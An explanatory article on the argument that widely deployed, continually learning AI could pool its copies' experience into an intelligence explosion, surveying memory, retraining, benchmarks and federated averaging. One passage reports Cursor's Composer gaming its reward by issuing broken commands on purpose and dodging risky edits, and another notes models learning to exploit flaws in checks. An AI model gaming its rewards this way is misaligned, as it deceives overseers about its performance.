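# The argument that widely deployed AI could cause an intelligence explosion

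## The argument and its premises

The argument that widely deployed AI could cause an intelligence explosion assumes that an AI model could learn on the job as people do, that its developer could combine what the model's many copies had learned, and that there would be enough computing power to run copies in most kinds of work. The model would then gain experience in a great many occupations at once, and might quickly become far more capable than any person, even if nobody found a better algorithm. Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview podcast often covers AI, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2025 and has since qualified it.

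### Models, copies and learning

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on vast amounts of text and on practice tasks, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to improve its output. Running the trained model to do work is called inference. Because the weights are numbers, the developer can load them onto as many machines as it has. Each running instance is a copy of the model, and all copies start from the same weights. The number of copies that can work at once depends on inference capacity, the computing power available for running them.

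After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. A copy can still adapt during a session because everything the user has typed is part of its input, which researchers call in-context learning. In the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes drafting text with a model. The first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and shows the model his version, the next suggestion is better. When the session ends, the model loses what it had learned about his taste. Some products keep a written summary of what happened, but Patel found this brittle. A coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out earlier because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student a page of notes.

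A developer can train a released model further, but this usually happens away from the job, on tasks that engineers have prepared. Patel found that models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience gained after release, without the loss of earlier abilities. How well a learner does this depends partly on its sample efficiency, meaning how much it improves from a given amount of experience. An assistant who learns an editor's preferences from three corrections is more sample-efficient than one who needs three thousand.

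The phrase "intelligence explosion" is much older than widely deployed AI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Forecasters now use "take-off" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and many of them expect it to follow Good's mechanism, with AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. This would be a research-driven explosion, which *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes as almost the default story of AI progress.

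In the deployment-driven explosion Patel describes, the gains come instead from experience that copies of the AI collect while doing jobs across the economy. The developer pools that experience so that every copy has what the others learned.

### Patel's statement of June 2025

The June essay mostly argues for patience. Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at chores such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips. But they stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and he had no way to get a model to do the same. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

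If the lack of continual learning limits the value of AI models, then models that have it should be more valuable, and Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" when it arrived. AIs would spread through the economy and learn their jobs as people do. Unlike people, they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel wrote that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further algorithmic progress.

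The word "functionally" ties the claim to what the system can do. A model with the working skills of a surgeon, a tax accountant and a structural engineer would count, whether or not it reasoned any better than before about an unfamiliar puzzle. In the clause about algorithms, Patel claims only that this kind of explosion could happen without further AI research, not that the research would stop. The model's weights would keep changing as experience came in, while its method of learning stayed the same.

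Most of the argument's force comes from the comparison with human workers. When an experienced nurse retires, the hospital keeps her notes and whatever she taught her colleagues, but loses the rest of what she knew, which her replacement needs years to relearn. A company's ten thousand employees each learn separately and can share their experience only through talk, writing and apprenticeship. Copies of a model have the same structure and start from the same weights, so at least in principle, the other copies could directly take over what one has learned.

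Patel did not think any of this was close. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. In a comment under Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the step from online learning to superintelligence reasonable, but added that it might not be so rapid if sample-efficient learning takes a great deal of computing power. This is a fair correction, because a model that needed enormous computing power to learn as well as a person could not do so in a million places at once.

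### Where the idea came from

Patel was already discussing "AI firms" and their advantages over human companies in December 2024, on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). He described the mechanism of pooling at length the following month in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025). He complained there that people who expect human-level AI focus on how clever a single model will be and overlook that, because it is digital, its owner can copy it, merge it with others and run it at whatever scale the hardware permits. He developed the essay with the AI forecasting researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

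Patel's essay on AI firms centres on "mega-Sundar", an AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive works from filtered reports and can't absorb what happens in hundreds of teams. Mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned, from customer conversations to engineering decisions. Patel compared this to Tesla, whose driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers, but he thought an AI firm could improve on that kind of gradual averaging, for instance through explicit summaries or direct edits to the weights. He imagined the specialised copies being made by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of one or more others. Humans, he wrote, learn under a terrible handicap because nobody can copy and paste the contents of a brain. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being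 roughly right about how such firms would work.

In April, Patel (2025) raised some of this as open questions under the heading "Hive minds" in *Questions about the Future of AI*. He asked whether central planning would work with AI. In its favour, he noted that the planner could learn directly from the experience of other AIs. Against it, he noted that the economy would grow more complex along with the planner. The Apple of 2025 might be able to plan the economy of Babylon, but not that of present-day America. He also asked how soon such hive minds would appear after the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can). His analogy for this weighs against his later "quite rapidly". The first AGIs might resemble the humans of 200,000 years ago, who already had the decisive advantages but still needed a very long period of cultural and technical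 development before they dominated the planet.

Mega-Sundar, the January version of the argument, assumes AIs that can already do basically anything a human can, and describes what one firm might do with them. The June version assumes much less, only a model that can learn as a person learns. It treats superhuman ability as a result of deploying that model across the whole economy, rather than as an assumption.

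### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Patel gives the fullest wording of the argument in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then ran the research company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thought two terms had misled the field into picturing a finished AI that leaves the laboratory able to do every job. One was AGI, which people coined in reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else. The other was pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, which uses a huge amount of text and improved models at more or less everything at once. He pointed out that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up the difference by learning continually.

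The superintelligence Sutskever had in mind was something like a brilliant and very eager fifteen-year-old who doesn't know much. Its makers send it out to be a programmer or a doctor, and it learns the work by trial and error, so deployment is part of how it learns. Patel restated this as a mind that can *learn* to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel then described two ways such a learner might become superintelligent. It might become as good as Sutskever at machine-learning research and improve its own algorithm. Even if that never happened, instances of one model might work throughout the economy, pick up every skill at the same time and merge what they had learned, making the model functionally superintelligent without any self-improvement in software. When asked whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever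 said that very rapid economic growth was possible, though its pace would be hard to predict because the world is so large. He estimated that the learner was 5 to 20 years away. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim that merging what the instances had learned would produce a superintelligence.

Sutskever and Patel also use the word "superintelligent" differently. Sutskever applies it to the fifteen-year-old from its first day, because it learns so well. Patel applies it to his model only later, because of what its copies have learned and shared. Sutskever accepts the premise of such a learner and expects companies to deploy it widely, but Patel added the pooling and what follows from it, so the interview is not Sutskever's endorsement of the whole argument.

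### The five premises

Written out in order, the argument needs the following.

1. A model can learn on the job about as well as a person. This covers tacit knowledge, such as what a particular client means by "urgent", as well as facts that the model could look up.
2. Its developer can pool what the copies learn, so that an improvement gained in one workplace reaches all the others and the copies don't lose other abilities in the process.
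3. Inference capacity allows very many copies to work in many different jobs.
4. Pooled experience keeps adding capability, well past the point at which the model matches an experienced human worker.
5. All this happens fast compared with earlier progress in AI.

The conclusion is that a single model would quickly become far more capable than any person at most kinds of work, without better algorithms. The fifth premise is partly a consequence of the other four, but it needs separate mention because those four could all hold and the process could still take thirty years.

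Breadth depends on the first three premises. Without pooling, the result would be a large workforce of separate specialists, each about as good as a person at one job. That would matter a great deal to the economy, but no single system would have learned more than one job. Breadth requires only a weak form of the fourth premise, because a model that is merely competent at every job needs only as much learning in each as an ordinary employee gets. Experience has to keep improving the model beyond that point only if it is to surpass the best people in each field.

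The argument also rests on an assumption about ownership, because a developer can pool only the experience it has access to. Earlier in November 2025, Patel had put the same argument to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Nadella agreed that the contest would be over if one model were deployed everywhere, saw all the data and learned continually. But he rejected that premise, because customers already use several models and he expected that to continue. Sutskever likewise told Patel that he expected competing companies to specialise, with one far ahead in litigation, for example, and another in some other complicated field. Several rival models could each learn every job if every developer had copies in every occupation, but not if the developers divided the occupations among themselves.

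Speed depends mostly on the number of copies, and a rough calculation shows the argument's appeal. If N copies work in one occupation at a human pace, they gather N years of experience in a year, and the equivalent of a forty-year career in 40/N years. With 10,000 copies, that takes about a day and a half. Having many copies can even make up for poor learning. A model that needed ten times as much experience as a person would take about fifteen days, provided somebody paid for the computing.

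But experience often can't simply be added up, as it is in this calculation. Ten thousand copies on their first day mostly meet first-day problems, and after a day and a half none of them has seen how a year-long project turned out. So the speed of the process depends on the number of copies, how often the developer pools what they learn, and how much of each copy's experience is new to the others.

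The claim that the rise in capability would be sudden is separate from the rest of the argument. A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, measured in years of earlier progress gained at once, and a rise can be very fast without containing one. A jump would require the ability to learn on the job to arrive nearly complete, when the inference capacity for a huge number of copies was already available. If the ability came in stages, with each version a little better at retaining what it learned, the gains would come in stages too. In the June essay, Patel predicted a huge discontinuity in the value of the models, but a few sentences later he predicted that companies would release a broken early version of continual learning long before a fully working one. By December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected gradual progress, with no runaway gain for the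 first model to learn this way. That drops the claim of suddenness but leaves the rest of the argument in place, since a model that took several years to learn every job would still end up knowing them all.

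## Whether a model can learn on the job

Many AI systems already learn on the job in a limited sense, by saving notes in one session and reading them in the next. But the argument's first premise requires a model to learn a job about as well as a new employee does, from a similar amount of experience, and without getting worse at anything else.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that more than fifty professionals helped to write, has a definition broad enough to cover both the notes and the new employee. It separates the model's weights, θ, from a stored state, s, which is everything the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes, procedures and records of past cases. The program around the model, called the harness, manages this state and puts the relevant parts of it into the model's input. After each stretch of work, numbered n, the system has some new experience, e, which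 includes what it did, what happened and any feedback it received. A learning rule, U, then turns the old weights and state into new ones:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Only s changes in a system with frozen weights, while further training changes the weights θ. Either change counts as continual learning if the system does later work better and keeps its useful earlier abilities. The definition doesn't limit how much experience the system can need, so a system that needed a million corrections to learn one client's taste would meet the definition but fall far short of the premise.

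In this notation, Patel's explosion without further algorithmic progress changes θ and s but not U. A system that could improve U would be improving its own way of learning, which is closer to the research-driven explosion.

### Long contexts

The simplest way for a model to keep its experience is to leave all of it in the input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it uses stored results from every earlier token in the session, so a correction from the first hour can still affect a sentence written in the tenth. If a session could last for months, this process, called in-context learning, would amount to learning on the job.

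Patel describes this hope in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast. Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become worth their pay, and the experience from those six months might one day fit in a model's input. Several companies already offer models that accept one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and two million is about 25 novels.

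Patel doesn't expect this to be enough. The stored results grow with every token, which he thinks can't continue as a model learns from more users. He points out that people compress what they learn, which seems to help them apply it elsewhere. Models also tend to get worse as their input gets longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told him that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then serves it with long ones. Patel infers that practice on short jobs may not carry over fully to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

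Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic doubt that would apply to an input of any length. Language models get most of their knowledge by imitating text by people whose brains changed as they learned. To imitate that learning, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce, in the temporary results of its calculations, what a learning algorithm achieves by changing the weights over millions of steps. Byrnes imagines a developer who removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text and then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's input. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. It computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than that, because it requires first understanding matrices, which in turn depend on earlier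 concepts. Writing notes to itself wouldn't help, since the same weights would have to make sense of the notes from scratch at every token.

One reply is that writing a token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A model could therefore break a long chain of thought into short ones, provided it learned to write explanations that its early layers could use straight away. Nobody has tested this. But reasoning models do solve problems that take far more steps than they have layers, so the difficulty can't affect every long chain of thought, and Byrnes's case is strongest where the concepts are new. Most jobs combine familiar concepts in new ways. A firm's billing rules may be unusual, for example, but they rely on concepts a model has already learned, such as invoices. If Byrnes is right, the difficulty is less of an obstacle to learning ordinary jobs than to going beyond what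 the best people in a field know.

### Notes and external memory

A system with external memory keeps selected lessons instead of the whole history, and the model's weights stay fixed. When a job ends, the model writes down what it should remember and the harness stores it. When a similar job comes up, a search finds the note and the harness puts it in the model's input.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much a model can learn this way from the feedback that businesses already have. All three work for The Memory Company and used its memory product. In their benchmark, an AI agent deals with a bank customer played by another model. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. It went through the full set of 97 tasks four times. One version of the agent kept nothing between attempts.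 A second received only a verdict of right or wrong after each conversation and wrote itself a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

Mistral Large's success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Sonnet with corrections solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while the version without memory stayed level.

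These are large gains for a system whose weights never change. But the agent saw every task four times, and the corrections contained the solution. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than look up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and each model also gained from rules the other had written. The first round is more revealing, because the agent scored about the same as it did without memory, even though by the later tasks its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones. The lessons helped mainly when a situation came back. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because most tasks in the benchmark depend on a separate rule, and they may be right. Still, a bank clerk who had dealt with ninety-nine unfamiliar requests would probably handle the hundredth better as a result.

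A lesson learned in one situation can also hurt performance in others. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-Coder-Next repair faulty programs from nine families, each with its own kind of fault, over twelve rounds. After each round, the model proposed a 360-character revision of its own instruction, which the system adopted only if it did better on fresh tests. In the first set of eight runs, only the first revision passed. It was learned from errors at the boundaries of a range, and it raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the model applied it to every task, the score on another family fell by 0.461. Over the whole sequence, the model averaged 0.713 with this memory and 0.775 with none. When the researchers supplied the same instruction for boundary tasks only, and changed nothing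 else, the average rose to 0.816.

In 27 further runs with the task families in random order, the agent averaged 0.848 with a separate memory for each family, 0.785 with one shared memory and 0.793 with none. But the system told the agent which family each task belonged to, and when a trained classifier had to identify the family instead, the average fell to 0.810. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.909 without memory and 0.914 with separate memories, a difference well within the noise.

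The test for accepting a lesson also mattered. Under the strict test, the agent returned 17 times to a family for which it already had a rule, and never replaced the rule with a better one. With a looser test, it finished with a score of 0.953 instead of 0.862, but 11 of the 287 revisions it accepted made its next score worse. An employee also has to choose between keeping a method that works and trying a new one, but usually knows which other parts of the job the new method will affect, whereas Cheng and colleagues had to keep the agent's lessons apart by hand.

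### Changing the weights

Today's models have two very large memories, their weights and their input, but no pathway from the input to the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes this as a kind of amnesia. Training on the job would provide the pathway. The system would collect records of its work, turn them into examples of what it should have done, and train on them. Developers already train models on prepared examples in large batches before release. The difficulty is doing this continually, with whatever material a job supplies.

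The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described as early as 1989. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that a neural network that trains on a new task can get drastically worse at the tasks it learned before. This happens because the same weights store many abilities. When a model trains only on contracts, its weights change in whatever way improves its work on contracts, even if that makes its Portuguese worse. Developers therefore normally mix all their training material together instead of presenting one subject after another.

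The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old material in with the new. It works, but the developer has to keep the old material and pay to train on it again. A second remedy protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. The system minimises not only its error on the new material, L, but the sum

L(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on it. Moving an important weight is therefore expensive, and moving an unimportant one costs little. The developer chooses λ, and with it the balance between keeping old abilities and gaining new ones. Distillation can serve the same purpose, if the developer trains the updated model to reproduce the old model's outputs on earlier tasks.

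Other remedies leave the original weights alone and add new ones. The most popular, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of extra weights. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, because it suits small changes but not large ones. Two designs from Google Research go further. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when it encounters surprising input, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that hold steady. This resembles a common account of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually.

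HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods probably just make a model forget a little less. People still select and prepare the material the model learns from, whereas someone learning a job has to do this herself and also work out what the problem is.

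An MIT system called SEAL, from June 2025, was an early step towards handing that work to the model. It read a passage, wrote training material about it and updated its weights on that material. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, taught it to write the kinds of material that led to better answers. Without the passage in its input, the updated model answered 47.0% of the questions about it correctly, against 33.5% for a model trained on the passage alone. But as SEAL trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. To learn which material worked, it also needed questions with known answers, which are seldom available on the job.

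Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed say forgetting is curable. Progress since 1989 partly supports this, since every remedy above reduces forgetting. But a cure would satisfy only half of the premise, because it would not by itself make a model more sample-efficient.

Developers also have practical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Tablan and colleagues point out that every update requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks. If a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist. And as the computer scientist Yejin Choi observed at Davos in January 2026, safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model has kept learning.

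### A test across 89 occupations

The studies of external memory each covered one kind of work. The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers 89 professional roles with 120 tasks, each made up of five consecutive assignments. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old processor design. It first lists the relevant fixes that the design's maintainers have published since, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, gets the patched version through a security review and finally writes a notice to customers about two chips already on sale. Later assignments draw on the results or methods of earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each assignment before it can see the next.

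The benchmark's developers ran 17 combinations of models and harnesses through 120 tasks of five assignments each, in a fixed order. The models' weights stayed frozen, but each harness kept its notes from one task to the next. In the first run, the agent had one attempt at each assignment. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median gain from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

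An agent can fail because it learned nothing from earlier assignments or because the work is hard, and these scores alone don't distinguish the two. Comparing the agent with a copy whose notes are erased before every task would isolate what it had carried over between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't report running it. Improvement on the second attempt doesn't show that the agent carries lessons between tasks either, since correcting a piece of work after feedback is different from doing the next piece better.

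In the second run, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks and all five in only 23%. This steep fall is also misleading, because an agent that fails once can't continue, so the figures would fall even if its ability stayed the same. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the pass rate among agents that had passed every earlier assignment: 66% at the second assignment, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These four rates show no sign of decline, but they don't prove that the agent learned either, because the tasks in which an agent reaches the fifth assignment are probably the easier ones.

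The grading may also have made the scores too low. An agent passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items. Another AI model does the marking, and if it wrongly marks one item as unmet, perfect work fails. In a sample, that model agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items. If its errors were independent, it would mark every item correctly in only about 42% of assignments. Errors probably cluster in the more difficult checklists, so the real figure should be higher.

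The effect of the harness is clearer. Six of the models ran with the same weights in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When they had a second attempt, they passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one harness and 16.8% in the other. A harness does much more than store notes, so not all of this difference comes from learning. Even so, much of what an AI worker can currently do depends on software that people have written around the model, and that software doesn't improve by itself as the model gains experience.

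### Skills that notes cannot carry

The evidence so far shows that models can learn facts and rules on the job. Patel's complaint in 2025 was instead about tacit skill, which a saxophone student gets from playing and can't get from another student's notes. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked whether the notes would really be useless if they ran to millions of words, the student could build tools, and the teacher could rewind time and send in the same student as often as he liked. Mowshowitz wrote that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

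He thought Patel's own problems had simpler solutions. Patel could give the model passages he had rewritten in his own style. When a coding assistant kept undoing an improvement, a comment in the code could explain why the improvement was there, as human programmers do for forgetful colleagues. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, goes further. He calls continual learning a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible, and expects larger systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning without any special effort.

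Mowshowitz argues convincingly that models can be useful without continual learning. Companies adapt their work to new tools all the time, and Patel may well have underestimated such models in 2025 when he said they would replace only a minority of office work. But in most of Mowshowitz's examples a person does the learning. Somebody has to choose the passages, notice that the assistant keeps making the same mistake and write the comment. The robot saxophonist would likewise rely on what a team of engineers had learned about saxophones. An intelligence explosion driven by deployment would require models to learn in millions of workplaces without anyone arranging it.

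In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt disagreed with Patel about how humans learn. He thought people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and changing a great deal in response. Reinforcement learning does the same thing in principle, but models are worse at it because they can't check their own work as reliably, particularly when training pushes them to find flaws in the check, and because they gain less from each example. Both weaknesses are matters of degree, and Greenblatt saw progress on both. He thought ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough for tidying transcripts and picking out clips, if anyone had offered it as a convenient product.

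Patel accepts more of this in his June 2026 essay than in his earlier one, and now describes the problem mainly as one of sample efficiency. He notes that models had improved much more slowly at using ordinary software, such as a shopping site, than at programming and mathematics, although it is just as easy to check whether the right item has arrived. He attributes the difference to developers being able to replay programming tasks. A developer can give a thousand copies of the model the same software project with the same missing feature, let them all try, and reinforce whatever worked. It can't send a thousand copies through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

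Developers can build replicas of common office programs for models to practise on, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can build good replicas themselves. He sees no equivalent for building a company, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. That work happens in the real world, the result may take months or years to appear, and nobody can run the same trial a thousand times with one argument changed to find out which argument persuaded the jury. A lawyer can learn from a few dozen cases because she learns a lot from each one. Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as many examples as a person does, and if that is even roughly right, a few dozen cases would teach them almost nothing.

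The leading laboratories expect that practice on enough replayable tasks will give a model a general ability to learn, which it can then use within a session on work that can't be replayed. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and the results so far don't settle it. Even if the approach works, what the model learns in one session won't carry over to the next. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to inference. Almost none of that work improves the model, although a model is exposed to an organisation's real mistakes and unwritten rules only when it is working there.

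The argument about replay is the best reason to doubt the first premise, because it explains both the successes and the failures. It fits programming well, and also the banking experiment, in which the agent improved on situations that recurred. It is weaker against a widely deployed model. A thousand copies in a thousand law firms could never try the same case twice, but together they would see a great many different cases, and the developer might be able to combine what they learned. So even if the first premise fails for a single copy, the argument for an intelligence explosion could still hold, but it would depend far more on combining what the copies learn.

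### The forecasts so far

Expert forecasts of when models will learn like people differ by several years, partly because the forecasters define such learning differently. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Amodei had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it would be easier than it seemed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers away from solving it.

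By October 2026, Douglas's forecast had not come true in any strong sense. Agents in products such as Claude Cowork and Codex can choose some of what they keep, but only within memory and skill procedures that people designed beforehand. *Continual Learning Exam* places this at the lowest of its five levels of learning ability, with early signs of the second. A system at the third level could adapt how it learns to an unfamiliar field, as a person does when changing careers. Douglas might still get partial credit if keeping good notes counts as learning, but an agent that finishes 28 of 120 jobs is a poor match for the learner described in the first premise.

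Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The first prediction is very easy to meet, because a memory file that makes an agent better at its next task already fits the formal definition. The second is consistent with the even odds he had given for 2032.

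Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that models would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about most other things, but his date was earlier because he expected AI systems to take over AI research first. Once they program better than any person, he argued, a method of learning that would otherwise have arrived in 2032 could arrive within the year. In his scenario, developers train the model on fresh material from real jobs every week, and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces this routine. Greenblatt also expected full automation of AI research to come before models matched the best human learners. On either account, an intelligence explosion driven by AI research would begin before the first premise of the deployment argument came true.

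## How the learning of many copies could be combined

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) why copies of a model can share what they learn more directly than people can. Identical digital models can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion weights would exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. By contrast, what a brain-like analog machine has learned depends on the quirks of its own hardware, so a younger machine can learn it only by imitating the older one's outputs, a process Hinton calls slow and painful.

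A trillion bits would hold the text of roughly 400,000 novels, but a message of that size may teach very little. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) points out that a weight update can't contain more information than the experience that produced it. If a copy has learned from one correction that a client dislikes bullet points, its update may be as large as any other, though the lesson would fit in a sentence. So the second premise depends less on how much data the copies can exchange than on whether the combined model keeps what each copy learned without getting worse at other work.

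### Retraining on records of work

The simplest method is to train one model on selected examples from all the copies' sessions and give every copy the new weights. A billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes. However, the records omit whatever nobody wrote down, such as why a manager frowned at a draft.

The developer has to select which of the model's attempts to train on, because a model trained on everything it wrote mostly learns to write what it would have written anyway. This selection requires information from outside the model about which attempts worked.

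At Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, the users do this by accepting or rejecting suggestions. The company's completion model, Tab, proposes the next edit as a programmer types, and it handled over 400 million requests a day according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version of the training rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

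0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays only when that chance is above 25%. Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release an updated model and collect the responses for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Tab had mainly learned when to suggest nothing.

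By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, an agent that writes and edits software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks for lost abilities and releases the new version. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

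So pooling already works in a language-model product, and one user's session can affect the model every other user gets that same day. But the gains are small for so much data. Programming also suits the method unusually well, because users typically respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks.

Pooling what copies learn also spreads faults. Cursor's training process originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so its model Composer learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and be penalized. It later learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions instead. Until engineers noticed these tricks and changed the rewards, each new release passed them on to every copy.

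### Ninety-six robots

The clearest evidence that a larger group of learners can improve a shared model comes from robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), two-armed robots of the same design practised five tabletop jobs, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories. People first trained a model for each job with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked without further instruction, and operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

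The model trained only on successful attempts, but failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the attempt ended and searched the successful attempts, including those by other robots, for similar moments. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments.

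In one day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing phones, producing more than 15 terabytes of recordings at about 1.6 gigabytes each. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had not contributed to the training. With the largest fleet tried for each of the five jobs, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The final models outperformed people operating the robots by remote control on every job.

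Smaller fleets gained less or got worse. Sixteen robots reached 86.7% on phone packing, while eight did worse than the model they had started with on both phone packing and stool assembly. Without the search for relevant successes, sixteen robots reached only 64.2%, well below the starting point, so simply training on every robot's successes would have made the model worse.

Each robot worked for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so a larger fleet had both more experience and more varied experience. The study can't show which of these helped. More importantly for the second premise, each job had its own model. The study showed that many copies can get better at one job together, but not that a single model can absorb what copies learn from five different jobs.

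### Averaging weight updates

Hinton's method combines the weights themselves. McMahan and colleagues developed a practical version for mobile phones, called federated averaging. A central server sends every device the same weights. Each device trains for a while on its own examples and returns its new weights, and the server computes

θ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ

where θₖ stands for the weights from device k, nₖ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total number of examples. The server then sends out the average and starts again.

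If every device takes only one training step on all its examples, averaging the results is the same as taking one step on everybody's examples together. Taking more steps between averages reduces the number of exchanges, by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. But the models on different devices then diverge, so averaging them is no longer equivalent to training on all the examples at once.

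Averaging models works better when they started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was better than either one if they had started from the same random weights, but very bad if they had started from different ones. Copies of one model always share a starting point, so Hinton's proposal is plausible as long as the developer combines them often.

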